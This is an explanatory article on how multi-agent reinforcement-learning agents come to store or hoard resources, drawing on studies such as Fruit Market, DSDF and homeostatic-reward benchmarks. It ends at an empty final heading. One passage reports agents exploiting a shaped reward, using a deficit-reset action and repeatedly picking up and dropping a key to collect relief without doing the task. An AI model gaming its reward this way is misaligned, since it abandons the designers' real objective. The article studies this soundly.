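# Resource hoarding and surplus acquisition in multi-agent reinforcement learning

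## How agents learn in a shared world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train in one environment, each learning from the rewards it receives. Researchers use these shared worlds to study competition, cooperation and trade, and many of the worlds contain something scarce, such as fruit, wood, stone or coins. Some agents gather or keep more of a resource than they can currently use. Whether such an agent is greedy or saving for bad times, or neither, depends on how it learned to behave that way.

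### A grid world with fruit trees

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe Fruit Market, a small world in which players can accumulate a surplus. Ten players move about a grid of tiles, some of which hold apple trees and some banana trees. A player standing on a ripe tree harvests two pieces of fruit, after which the tree takes 50 time steps to bear again. The fruit goes into the player's inventory, and the player eats it when it chooses. Johanson and colleagues note that in most reinforcement-learning environments an agent instead consumes a rewarding object as soon as it touches it, which leaves it no way to store a surplus.

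Eating a fruit gives the player a reward and resets its hunger level to 30. The level then falls by one each step. When it reaches zero, the player receives a reward of −1 per step until it eats again. Walking reduces the player's reward by 0.25 per tile.

At every step, each player gets an observation made up of a 15-by-15-tile patch of the map, mostly ahead of it, and numbers for its inventory, hunger, last action and reward, and any trade offers from nearby players. It then takes one of 28 actions. Seven are for moving, turning or standing still, two are for eating, and the other 19 make or cancel a trade offer. After 1,000 steps the episode ends, and a new one starts on a newly generated map.

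In mathematics, a world like this is called a Markov game. It has a set of states, each describing everything that is true of the world at one moment (which trees are ripe, where each player stands, what each one carries). A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, based on the present state and all the players' actions. "Markov" means that once these are known, earlier history doesn't change the probabilities. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the states and the transition rule belong to the world as a whole, while each agent has its own observations, actions and reward. One player's harvest therefore changes what the next player finds, even if neither is ever rewarded for what happens to the other.

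### Policy, return and value

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In Fruit Market, the policy is a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each of the 28 actions. A memory layer carries information over from earlier steps. The network starts with random weights, so the agent initially has no information about what its observations mean, what its actions do, or whether the other moving shapes are learners like itself.

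Training aims at a high return. The return is the sum of the agent's future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If it is zero, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 on reaching its goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by arriving sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at each step, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 behaves as if it expected about 100 more steps.

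The discount factor strongly affects how much an agent gains from storing resources. At 0.99, a reward 30 steps away keeps 74% of its weight, but one 300 steps away keeps only 5%. At 0.9, a reward 30 steps away keeps only 4%, so storing a resource for that long would rarely be worthwhile.

The value function gives the expected return from a state for an agent that follows a particular policy from then on. The definition has to include the policy because ten apples in the inventory add to the expected return only if the agent's policy leads it to eat them.

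### How reward changes behaviour

The agents in Fruit Market learn by a method of the actor-critic family. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second output of the network, an estimate of the value function, and it improves by comparing its predictions with what happens next. In its simplest form, which Murphy gives as temporal-difference learning, the correction after each step is

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

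where s is the state the agent was in, s′ the state it has reached, r the reward it got on the way and η a small number that sets the size of the correction. If the reward plus the discounted value of the new state comes to more than the old estimate, the estimate rises.

Suppose an agent happens to have a fruit in its inventory when its hunger level reaches zero, and eats it. In earlier episodes hunger usually meant a run of penalties, so this turns out better than the critic predicted, and the estimate for "hungry, with one fruit" goes up. The next time the agent passes through the state just before that one, its estimate goes up as well, because a more valuable state now follows it. Over many episodes the increase spreads backwards, to states in which the agent is full and carrying a fruit. (Johanson and colleagues use a version that counts the rewards of several steps before falling back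 on the estimate, which speeds this up.)

Training then uses the critic to update the policy. If an action leads to a higher return than the critic predicted for that state, training makes the action more likely in similar states, and if the return is lower, less likely. The difference between the return and the prediction is called the advantage. After training, the policy chooses actions without the critic.

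All this takes a great deal of repetition. Johanson and colleagues trained 16 agents with separate networks, drew ten of them for each episode, and continued until the agents had been through 800 million steps on average, or some 800,000 episodes each. The main difficulty, which repetition does not remove, is the delay between an action and its reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the credit assignment problem as learning how much an action influenced a later outcome. An agent may take 30 other actions, most of them irrelevant, between harvesting a fruit and needing it, and the reward does not show which action mattered. Many learning methods credit the actions closest to the reward, which works badly when an early action was responsible for it.

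Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of an agent that must pick up a key to open a door much later. Picking up the key achieves nothing unless the agent goes on to open the door. Similarly, storing a fruit helps only if the agent later eats it at a useful moment, and early in training the rest of the agent's policy is close to random.

Other learners make the problem worse because the best behaviour for one agent changes as the others learn, so the experience it has gathered goes out of date. If the other agents learn to strip the trees sooner, a fruit in one agent's inventory becomes more valuable to it, even though neither the fruit nor that agent has changed.

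### Other routes to a full inventory

The learning described so far is model-free, meaning the agent adjusts its policy and value estimates without building a model of how the world works. In model-based learning, as Murphy explains, the agent first learns to predict the next state and reward that follow from each action, then computes a policy from those predictions, for instance by searching through possible sequences of actions. A model-based agent could simulate the next 40 steps, find a gap between this meal and the next one, and keep a fruit for it. A model-free agent might keep the same fruit for just as long, and an observer could not tell the two apart. Even a network trained without an explicit model may learn to do some planning internally.

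An agent can also fill its inventory because the designer has rewarded it for carrying items. The task reward is given for what the designer wants done, and reward shaping adds further rewards to speed up learning. To encourage harvesting, a designer might well add a reward of 0.1 per step for every fruit an agent carries. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fruit carried for a whole episode would then earn a discounted total of nearly 10. If eating the fruit earns 1 and hunger can be ignored, the agent does best never to eat it.

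There is a safe form of bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score that the designer assigns to each state, leaves the best policies exactly as they were. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: from a given starting state the discounted bonuses add up to the same constant for every policy, so no policy can gain by collecting them. If Φ is 0.1 for each fruit in the inventory, the agent gets 0.099 on picking one up, loses 0.001 for each step it carries it and loses 0.1 on eating it. After discounting, this comes to zero however long it waits. (Where episodes end, Φ must also be zero at the end, or fruit left in hand would still pay.)

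Designers do not always keep to this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which deals with reward functions written by language models, does not claim the guarantee for its own shaping rewards and identifies repeated per-step bonuses as the more troublesome kind. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that some of the literature uses "reward shaping" for any change to the reward, so readers have to check what each experiment rewarded. Sometimes the task reward itself rewards holdings, and a large stock is then simply a high score. Johanson and colleagues point out that agents receive reward for carrying coins in the AI Economist, a simulated economy that Zheng and colleagues published in 2020.

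An experimenter can also use a language model as the policy by describing a world to it in words, prompting it to choose an action, reporting the result and prompting it again. The model's network normally stays unchanged throughout. Reinforcement learning may have had a large part in producing the model, but the rewards were for other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) surveys how developers use reinforcement learning for this purpose. If a prompted model stores food, the rewards in that world have not trained it to do so. The behavior must come from its earlier training, the wording of the prompt or its reasoning on the spot.

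### What a spare fruit is worth

In a simplified version of the grid world, every fruit gives a reward of 1. The plain model-free agent, which gets no bonus for carrying anything, has just eaten and has one fruit left over. Its hunger level will reach zero in 30 steps, but it will not get another fruit until step 40.

If it eats the spare fruit now, it gets 1, and its hunger level stays where it was, at the maximum. If it eats the fruit at step 30 it still gets 1, and it also averts ten hunger penalties of 1 each, at steps 30 to 39. With a discount factor of 0.99 the fruit is then worth

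γ³⁰ × [1 + (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹)] ≈ 0.74 × 10.56 ≈ 7.8

The 0.74 is the weight of a reward 30 steps away. The 10.56 is the value of the meal at step 30, which is 1 for the fruit plus 9.56 for avoiding the ten penalties, each of which counts slightly less than the one before. Keeping the fruit is worth almost eight times as much as eating it immediately.

The result depends equally on the discount factor and the gap in supply. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the fruit is worth only about 0.3, so the agent does better to eat it immediately. Keeping it becomes the better choice when the discount factor is above about 0.93. If the agent could count on a ripe tree at step 30, it would have no penalties to avoid, and the stored fruit would be worth 0.74, compared with 1 for eating it immediately.

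An agent may not learn to keep the fruit even if keeping it earns more reward, because avoiding a penalty only gives the agent a reward of zero. In the rewards it actually receives, the agent gets about −6.1 for eating at once and about 0.74 for waiting. The difference is still 6.8, but the agent can learn this only by going hungry in other episodes.

The agent also has to hold on to a fruit. An agent choosing uniformly among 28 actions, only one of which eats the fruit it has, will keep that fruit for 30 steps about a third of the time. But eating gives an immediate reward, so the agent is likely to learn it early, and once it eats with a probability of one half at each step, the chance of a 30-step wait is below one in a billion. Johanson and colleagues describe the same problem for trade, where agents that have learned to eat their fruit have none left to experiment with. However, the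 agent can learn to wait gradually. Picking a fruit three steps before hunger sets in and eating it when hunger starts is enough to begin raising the value estimates, and the wait can lengthen from there.

Learning can therefore favour storage even though nothing in the agent represents the future. When the trained agent leaves its fruit uneaten, its network is using the current view, inventory and hunger level to assign a low probability to eating. It learned to do this because of hunger in past episodes. The critic did make a kind of forecast during training, but only as a single number that did not represent hunger, trees and fruit separately.

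The agent in this example will also use the fruit before it can restock, so keeping it is sensible storage and not yet a surplus. The remaining questions are whether agents ever hoard more than they will use before restocking, what makes hoarding advantageous, and whether an agent has reasons for it or only a habit that reward has shaped.

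## What counts as hoarding

Whether an agent has too much of something depends on how much it will use and when it can get more. Its need is the amount of a resource it will use before it can next restock, and its surplus is whatever it holds above its expected need:

surplus = holdings − expected use before the next restocking

Hoarding means acquiring or keeping a surplus when the agent could have used it, left it or given it up. The term implies no blame here. A hoard may help or hurt the agent, and it may or may not harm others.

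*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a simulation in which four agents run by language models share an energy reserve. Each agent has to cover a demand of 10.0 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh of its own left from the day, so it needs 2.75 kWh from the reserve in every round. An agent that drew 4 kWh would have a surplus of 1.25 kWh. But an empty reserve would not prove that any agent had taken a surplus. Four agents that draw exactly what they need take 11.0 kWh a round, which is more than the reserve can regrow in the experiment's scarce conditions, even at its fastest.

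Overconsumption is also distinct from hoarding. An agent that eats each fruit as soon as it picks it keeps nothing in its inventory, so it has no surplus, however many it eats.

Keeping a surplus counts as hoarding only if the agent could have done otherwise, because many environments fill the inventory automatically. In Fruit Market, every harvest gives the player two fruits whether or not it has a use for both, and no action drops a fruit. The player can still eat the second fruit or offer it for trade, so keeping it is a choice. Without those options, a full inventory would show only which tiles the player had walked over.

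### One stock, four meanings of need

In the simplified fruit world, suppose an agent has just eaten and holds four fruits. Its hunger level reaches zero 30 steps after each meal. The agent can restock when the trees ripen at step 40, unless other players strip them first. There is a one in five chance of that, in which case the agent must wait until step 100. If it can restock at step 40, it uses one fruit, at step 30. If not, it uses three, at steps 30, 60 and 90. Its expected need is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 fruits, which leaves a surplus of 2.6.

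Some of that surplus is worth keeping. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the third fruit has an expected value of about 1.4, compared with 1 for eating it immediately. If the trees fail, the agent eats the fruit at step 90 and averts ten hunger penalties, which is worth about 4.3 after discounting. If the trees are ripe, it can eat the fruit at step 40 for a discounted reward of 0.67. The agent will not need the fourth fruit in either case, so it gains nothing by keeping it, and the fruit loses value with every step of waiting.

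Holding three fruits therefore maximizes the agent's own return, even though that is more than twice its expected need. The first 1.6 fruits of the surplus are a buffer, which is surplus that raises the agent's return because supply or need is uncertain. The fourth fruit is excess because keeping it lowers the agent's return. An observer can identify a surplus by counting, but must estimate what each further unit is worth to the agent to tell whether any of the surplus is excess.

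The verdict changes if "need" is defined differently, for example as the satiation point, the amount that fills the agent now. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), simulated foragers have a satiety level that cannot exceed 100, and any nourishment beyond that is wasted. Foragers whose networks received their satiety as an input often paused in front of food before eating it, but only when their satiety was already high. They spent more than twice as much time standing still as foragers without that input. The satiation point is a sensible measure for an animal that cannot store food. It is too strict for the agent with four fruits, because the agent is already full and all four would count as surplus, including the one it will eat at step 30.

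A designer can also define need as a quota. If the task is to collect five fruits per episode, the agent with four needs one more, regardless of how many it expects to eat. Need could also be defined as the stock beyond which one more unit adds no return, which is three fruits in this example.

| Meaning of need | Need | Surplus in a stock of four |
|---|---|---|
| Expected use before restocking | 1.4 | 2.6 |
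| Amount that fills the agent now | 0 | 4 |
| A quota of five | 5 | none |
| Stock beyond which another fruit adds no return | 3 | 1 |

The last meaning covers only wasteful surplus, so it excludes every surplus that benefits the agent, and those are the cases that most need explaining. A surplus may benefit an agent as a buffer or through denial, which is taking or holding a resource so that rivals lack it. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, hiders lock away the ramps that seekers could climb. Expected use before restocking is the better baseline because it leaves open why the agent holds the surplus.

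### When more is always better

An agent that takes as much as it can is not hoarding if it keeps nothing. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a set of benchmark grid worlds, including a warm-up task that scores only food and rewards every pickup equally, with no upper limit. When the map layout changed between episodes, agents trained with DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, averaged about 19.9, the same as a program of handwritten rules, while an agent acting at random got 0.85. The trained agents take food about as fast as the world allows, but they eat it on the spot, so they hold nothing. They also do not exceed a need, because no amount would be enough. Agents that strip a common pool are likewise not hoarding unless they keep what they take.

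Money is harder to classify. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, used their simulated economy to study taxation. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house uses one piece of each material and pays between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. An agent's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23

where C is the number of coins it holds and L the labour it has performed so far. The reward at each step is the change in u.

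Under this formula, each extra coin adds less utility than the one before, but always adds some. At 100 coins, one more adds about 0.35, and at 1,000 coins about 0.20. An agent therefore has reason to stop only when the labour required outweighs the gain. Building a house takes 2.1 units of labour, so once a builder has roughly 880 coins, a house that pays 10 coins is no longer worth building, even with free materials. A house that pays 30 coins remains worth building at much higher coin totals.

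Agents spend some coins on wood and stone, and they cannot bid more than they have. They are also rewarded for holding coins, so keeping a coin is a way of using it. Read literally, the definition would still count every coin beyond the next few purchases as surplus. It makes more sense to count holding as use wherever agents are rewarded for it, and by that standard no pile of coins in this economy is a hoard.

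The same rule applies to the shaping bonus for carried fruit, but the bonus makes the training reward differ from the task reward. An agent that never eats because carrying fruit earns more reward does well by the training reward, but almost all its stock is excess by the task reward that the designer cared about. A claim that such an agent hoards means little until the researcher says which reward defines its need.

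### Agents that overshoot a quota

Quotas should make it simpler to decide what counts as hoarding, and in one experiment agents exceeded theirs. In *DSDF*, Perepu and Dey (2021) placed six agents on a 30-by-30 grid with 100 food items, which contained different amounts of food. Three agents were deterministic and always took the action their policy chose. The other three were noisy, as worn-out robots might be, and took a random action instead with a probability of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. In each group, the three agents had targets of 20, 30 and 60 units of food, making 220 units across both groups. Perepu and Dey added actions for carrying food and for leaving it for another agent, and intended agents with too much to give up the extra.

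All six agents shared one reward. The DSDF method gives each agent its own discount factor, at least 0.9 for the deterministic agents and lower for the noisy ones, so the deterministic agents learn from more distant consequences. When the grid held 220 units, enough for everyone, two of the deterministic agents reached their targets in all ten test episodes, and the third, with a target of 60, did not. When it held only 200 units, all three deterministic agents exceeded their targets. Agents trained with two older methods ended up with less.

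Perepu and Dey explain that when there is too little food for everyone, the team's reward has to depend more on its reliable members. The overshoot would be a good strategy if the reward counted the total food collected, but a mistake if it counted progress towards each target. The deterministic agents' targets total 110, which leaves at most 90 units for the noisy agents, whose targets also total 110, and every unit the deterministic agents collect above target widens that gap. Perepu and Dey say only that they added the targets to the reward, so either reading is possible. DSDF earned a higher average reward than the older methods in the scarce case, but it also differs from them in other ways, so the overshoot may not be the reason.

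The overshoot is an error by the designers' stated aim, since the agents could have left the extra food for teammates who were short. It is unclear whether taking the extra food increased the agents' training reward. An ablation (removing one feature, usually retraining, and comparing the results) could test this by giving no reward for food above target. It is also unclear whether the agents were still carrying the extra food or had consumed it. Perepu and Dey state the targets as amounts to consume, yet describe the leaving action as dropping food an agent has consumed. If the agents still had the food, this is hoarding under the definition, though a weak case.

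### Stock for sale and leftovers

An agent's need may include goods it will never consume. In Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy, agents with little building skill learned to earn a living by gathering and selling materials, while skilled agents bought materials and built. A gatherer that builds nothing can only sell its wood, so its expected use has to include expected sales. If it sells a piece every 10 steps and takes 30 steps to fetch more, it needs a stock of three pieces.

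The market rules make some stock unavoidable. An agent cannot offer wood it doesn't have, an unmatched offer stays open for 50 steps, and an agent may have five offers open for each material. Five pieces of wood in a gatherer's inventory may be the five it has put up for sale. An agent has a surplus when it holds more than it can expect to sell before it next gathers, and even a surplus may be profitable. Holding wood back could raise its price. It could also delay a tax bill, because taxable income in this economy is the change in an agent's coins over a tax year, and wood does not count until the agent sells it or builds with it. Zheng and colleagues found that high-income agents learned to shift income between years to lower their taxes. Testing whether agents also stockpiled materials for this purpose would require comparing their inventories just before and just after the end of a tax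 year.

Leftovers at the end of an episode are the least informative kind of surplus. An agent has no future use for anything at the last step, so everything it holds then counts as surplus. A Fruit Market player's observation doesn't include a clock, though its memory layer might let it keep a rough count of the steps. Without that count, the player has the same reasons to store a fruit at step 990 as at step 500, and the fruit goes to waste only because the episode ends. The surplus is more informative when a player ends with 12 fruits and has held about 12 since step 300, because it lasted through several chances to restock. Leaving the final restocking interval out of the analysis removes most of the problem.

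### Rewards that penalise excess

Researchers can also build "enough" into the reward. A homeostatic reward, named after the way bodies keep variables such as temperature within limits, penalises an agent for having too much as well as too little. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an agent's energy falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The ideal level is zero. The agent's drive is the square of its energy's distance from zero, and the agent earns reward by reducing that drive. At an energy level of −0.2, a meal brings it to −0.1 and cuts the drive from 0.04 to 0.01. At 0.1, the same meal brings it to 0.2 and raises the drive from 0.01 to 0.04, so the agent loses as much reward as it gained from the first meal. The episode ends if any agent's energy goes above 1 or below −1.

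This makes the use of food predictable, since one meal covers about 33 steps. It also penalizes overeating, but not hoarding, because carried food has no effect on the agent's energy. An agent in that grid world can carry only one portion, but with a larger inventory it could fill every slot without penalty. A bounded reward limits the stock only if the designer applies the penalty to the stock.

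Pihlakas penalizes deficiency and oversatiation separately, and standard agents did badly in a November 2025 version of the paper. On the food homeostasis task with changing map layouts, the handwritten rules averaged 8.20 and the random agent −90.75. Agents of three standard types, each trained for about a million steps, scored between −90.68 and −92.35. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, scored −92.75 in its single trial. DQN agents and GPT-4o-mini had both been nearly perfect when more food was always better. However, the scores on the homeostasis task combine the two penalties, so they do not show how much of the loss came from too much food and how much from too little. Even proven overeating would not be hoarding, because the agents eat the food where they find it.

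Pihlakas argues that bounded objectives reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether they also protect against exploitation, using single agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, each agent had three internal deficits, for exploring, grasping and opening. Each deficit starts an episode at 0.5, grows with time and falls when the agent does the matching thing. With D as the sum of their squares, the extra reward at each step is the fall in D. Over an episode these falls add up to

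(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

because every intermediate term cancels, D₀ is 3 × 0.5² and D_T cannot be negative. No behaviour can collect more than 0.75 in relief.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all three deficits to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. Agents could have earned more by reaching the goal. An agent that never reaches it can earn at most 0.75 in total, whereas on each of 200 sampled maps Metoyer found a route that used the reset once or twice, reached the goal and returned at least 1.46. The agents also didn't learn to exploit the reset efficiently. Their choices stayed close to random, which in replays was enough to collect 93 to 96% of the available relief. Metoyer suggests that frequent small reliefs drowned out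 the rare reward for reaching the goal, but says this explanation is untested. In the setting where Metoyer varied the penalty for a reset, agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01 and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

Some agents also showed a form of exploitation that resembles hoarding. In versions of the key task without the reset action, they repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, since each pickup relieved the grasping deficit. No agent did this when deficits grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did when they grew by 1/30. At a still faster growth rate, agents averaged between 137 and 184 pickup attempts per episode in replays, and the total relief was negative because the other two deficits stayed high. The habit did not persist in the second task, or in the first when Metoyer switched off a step that rescales the learning signal. A researcher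 who counted pickups would see constant acquisition, but the agent never held more than one key.

### What a study has to measure

Inventory accounts avoid that mistake. *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (2025) gives a standard form, for a store that hands out donated goods. Applied to an agent, it becomes

stock now = stock before + amount acquired − amount used or given away

with the result limited to the range from zero to the agent's capacity. The paper also defines overflow, the amount lost because the store is full, and stockout, the shortfall when the stock cannot cover what the store hands out. Frequent overflow means that the agent keeps acquiring what it cannot hold. Frequent stockouts suggest that even a large average stock may be too small.

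Before calling its agents hoarders, a study should report:

- The inventory of each resource at every step, with the agent's capacity. A total at the end of the episode does not show how long the surplus lasted.
- Every use, with eating, building, selling, giving away and spoilage recorded separately, along with the actions the agent had for getting rid of the resource. Researchers should record use in the world itself, because an internal signal such as Metoyer's deficits can fall without the agent using anything.
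- The restocking interval, including how much it varies. In the fruit example an average wait of 52 steps would justify one spare fruit, and only the one in five chance of a 100-step wait justifies three.
- The cost of storage. Goods may rot, take up slots or slow the agent down, and an agent that stores a fruit always gives up the reward for eating it now.
- The full reward formula and the discount factor, including any shaping bonus and any payment for holding.

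A control condition with plentiful supply is also useful. *Draining the Energy Commons* includes a version of its shared energy reserve in which regrowth exceeds the agents' combined need, to check whether the prompt or the available actions cause depletion on their own. The equivalent for a hoarding study would be the same world with trees that are always ripe. An agent that still carried four fruits there would not be keeping them in case of a shortage.

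## Why agents in Fruit Market carry spare fruit

Fruit Market is the closest documented case of learning agents that keep more of a resource than they can currently use. Johanson and colleagues, then at the AI laboratory DeepMind, built it to see whether agents could learn to trade from scratch, and found that agents needed spare fruit to trade. The agents learned to carry extra fruit when going hungry reduced their reward. When hunger had no penalty, agents under otherwise identical rules carried almost no fruit and did not learn to trade.

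### Apple farmers and banana farmers

Each episode has five apple farmers and five banana farmers, and agents never change roles. An apple farmer that steps onto a ripe apple tree harvests two apples immediately. On a ripe banana tree, it has only a 5% chance per step of harvesting two bananas, so it waits 20 steps on average. But it gets a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. Banana farmers have the same odds and rewards with the fruits swapped.

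An apple farmer therefore does best to harvest apples and swap them for bananas. It has 18 actions that each offer one, two or three pieces of one fruit for one, two or three of the other, and a nineteenth that cancels the offer. The offer stays open, and players within four tiles can see it. When two players within that distance are each willing to give at least what the other asks, the environment exchanges the fruit in a single step, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving any in return.

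Players can offer only fruit they hold, so they must carry more to make larger trades. In a population with equal numbers of apple and banana trees, the most common exchange went from one for one to two for two, then to three apples for two bananas, and finally to three for three.

### What hunger does to the value of an apple

A player starts to lose 1 reward per step after 30 steps without eating. Eating two apples in a row barely extends that time, because any fruit only resets the hunger level to its maximum. A player therefore has to carry spare fruit to protect itself against later hunger.

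An apple is worth 1 to an apple farmer that has just eaten. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Johanson and colleagues used, it is worth about 27 to an apple farmer whose hunger level is zero and who would find no other food for 30 steps. The reward for eating accounts for 1 of this, and the penalties avoided account for the other 26. The total is more than three bananas are worth to a farmer that is full.

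Hunger lowers an agent's score most when the agent has not yet learned to find food. An agent that never moves or eats scores −970, because the penalties begin after 30 steps and continue for the remaining 970. Johanson and colleagues also trained a population with A2C, an older actor-critic method, and eight of its 16 agents never did better than −970.

Hunger is a minor threat to well-trained agents. A player can avoid it for a whole episode by eating 33 fruits at regular intervals. In a world with twice the usual number of apple trees, trained apple farmers earned just over 1,000 reward per episode from bananas, so they ate about 130, or one every eight steps, and their hunger penalties were close to zero. Avoiding hunger is therefore a better explanation for carrying spare fruit early in training than late.

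### Three populations

To test the effect of the hunger penalty, Johanson and colleagues compared three populations trained from scratch. The "Hunger" population had the usual rules. In "No Hunger" they set the penalty to zero, though agents could still observe their hunger level falling. In "Restricted No Hunger" they also removed the 5% chance of harvesting the other role's fruit, so an apple farmer could get bananas only by trading. They report inventories for the first 80 million of the 800 million training steps.

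| Population | Hunger penalty | Chance of harvesting the preferred fruit | Fruit carried | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 1 per step | 5% | An excess of the farmer's own fruit | Emerges very quickly |
| No Hunger | None | 5% | Less than one of each type on average | Virtually none |
| Restricted No Hunger | None | 0% | Almost none at first, then an excess from about 30 million steps | Emerges at about 30 million steps |

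Removing the penalty substantially lowered the agents' combined reward because they lost the reward they had been getting from trade. The penalty can only take reward away, but trained agents avoid nearly all of it, so removing it had little direct benefit.

Johanson and colleagues consider two possible reasons why trade failed. One is that agents learn to eat fruit as soon as they have it, which leaves them nothing to experiment with. The other is that they harvest the wrong fruit, and an apple farmer that holds only bananas has nothing useful to trade to a banana farmer. An apple farmer standing on a ripe banana tree earns an expected 0.8 reward per step (a 5% chance of two bananas worth 8 each). An apple tree gives it 2 at once but then stays bare for 50 steps, so the farmer has to walk on. Without the penalty, apple farmers harvested mostly bananas and ate them.

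The restricted population separates these explanations because its farmers can harvest only the fruit that the other role prefers. Trade still emerged there, which would have been unlikely if eating too soon were the whole problem, so the choice of fruit to harvest must matter. But the agents at first ate nearly everything they picked, and trade took longer to appear than in the Hunger population. Johanson and colleagues conclude that both problems contribute.

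The restriction also makes trade the only way to get the preferred fruit, whereas an unrestricted apple farmer can get bananas by waiting. Trade may therefore have emerged partly because restricted farmers would do so poorly without it. A fourth population with both the penalty and the restriction would show how much the penalty adds once every farmer harvests tradable fruit.

The restricted farmers also began to carry extra fruit at about the time they began to trade, even though they faced no hunger penalty. Spare fruit can therefore help agents in ways besides avoiding hunger.

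### From reserve to trading stock

In the Hunger population, apple farmers initially ate their own apples and later switched to bananas they got by trading. According to Johanson and colleagues, the switch starts with the penalty, which gives an agent a reason to keep one or two extra fruits. While carrying them, the agent sometimes makes an offer at random, and occasionally a nearby player accepts. The agent then learns that it can trade an apple for a banana.

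From that point, trade gives an agent a stronger reason to carry apples than hunger did. If an apple farmer can swap one apple for one banana, the apple brings a reward of 8 instead of 1. Ignoring hunger and the penalty for walking, the farmer does better to keep the apple than eat it if the swap will happen within about 200 steps. A farmer with a reliable supply of trees would have no reason to keep an apple that long as insurance.

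On another map, Johanson and colleagues used thin walls to separate an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region between them, with four players in each. The players could not cross the walls, but they could trade over them. By the last quarter of training, an apple farmer in the middle region was carrying apples almost entirely to sell them, selling 187 per episode and eating only 3. It also ate 235 bananas per episode, seven times as much fruit as it needed to avoid hunger.

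Johanson and colleagues describe the hunger penalty as initial reward shaping that helps agents discover trade without determining their final behavior. If that is right, farmers that already trade should keep carrying fruit after an experimenter removes the penalty. Each population in their experiments trained under one fixed set of rules, so this prediction remains untested.

### Merchants

Some agents began buying fruit to resell it when Johanson and colleagues cut the number of trees in the middle region to a quarter on the map with thin walls. Three apples usually cost one banana in the apple-rich region, while two apples sold for three bananas in the banana-rich region. An apple farmer in the middle could therefore buy six apples for two bananas on one side and sell them for nine bananas on the other.

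Eating the two bananas immediately would have earned the agent a reward of 16, while eating nine later earns 72 before discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is still larger if the round trip takes less than about 150 steps, ignoring the penalty for walking. But the agent has to give up its most rewarding food first, and it learns that this increases its total reward only if it completes the rest of the sequence.

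Two of the four apple farmers in the middle region became merchants early in training, and a third did so late. Two of the four banana farmers also became merchants. The two early apple merchants bought 52% and 53% of their apples and harvested the rest, while the banana merchants bought 52% and 43% of their bananas. On average, the early apple merchants earned 945 reward per episode, 22% more than the other two apple farmers, and the banana merchants earned 1,237, 32% more than the other two banana farmers.

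Trading may not explain the whole gap, since agents that discover a difficult strategy may also be better at harvesting or bargaining. However, the merchants harvested less of their own fruit than their neighbours did and still ate more of the fruit they preferred, which suggests that buying and selling had replaced some of their farming.

Whether agents became merchants also depended on how scarce trees were in the middle region. None did when the region had at least half its usual number of trees. When it had a tenth, which averaged fewer than three trees for four players, three of the four agents in each role became merchants. With only those trees, the players would have gone hungry even if they had harvested every fruit as soon as it ripened.

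### How much fruit they held

Merchants keep fruit that they could eat, but the fruit they expect to sell counts as need. Johanson and colleagues list how many fruits each agent in the middle region harvested, bought, ate and sold. Adding the fruit harvested and bought, then subtracting the fruit eaten and sold, gives each agent's stock at the end of an episode. Because the agents have no clock, this stock should be close to what they hold at a random time.

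With a quarter of the usual trees, the four agents that had become merchants early ended an episode with 4.3 to 6.0 fruits of both types combined, while the other four ended with 2.3 to 3.2. One of the apple merchants harvested or bought apples about 41 times per episode, and it ate or sold about 2.4 apples between restockings. It had 2.8 apples left at the end, so most of what it held was working stock and its surplus was less than half an apple.

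Apple farmers that never bought apples let us test the hunger explanation. If they were keeping apples mainly to protect against a shortage, their stocks should have held steady or grown as trees became scarcer.

| Trees in the middle region | Apples sold per episode | Apples left at the end | Steps of sales covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number | 187.3 | 4.2 | 22 |
| Three quarters | 140.8 | 3.4 | 24 |
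| Half | 101.7 | 2.0 | 20 |
| One quarter (one agent) | 66.4 | 1.4 | 21 |

The stocks shrank by two thirds, almost exactly in step with sales, as one would expect if agents were holding the fruit to sell. The evidence is modest because the figures are small differences between large averages, each row comes from a separate population, and scarce trees also make any reserve harder to build. Still, it suggests that once agents had learned to trade, how much fruit they held depended more on how much they sold than on the risk of hunger.

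### How far the buffer explanation holds

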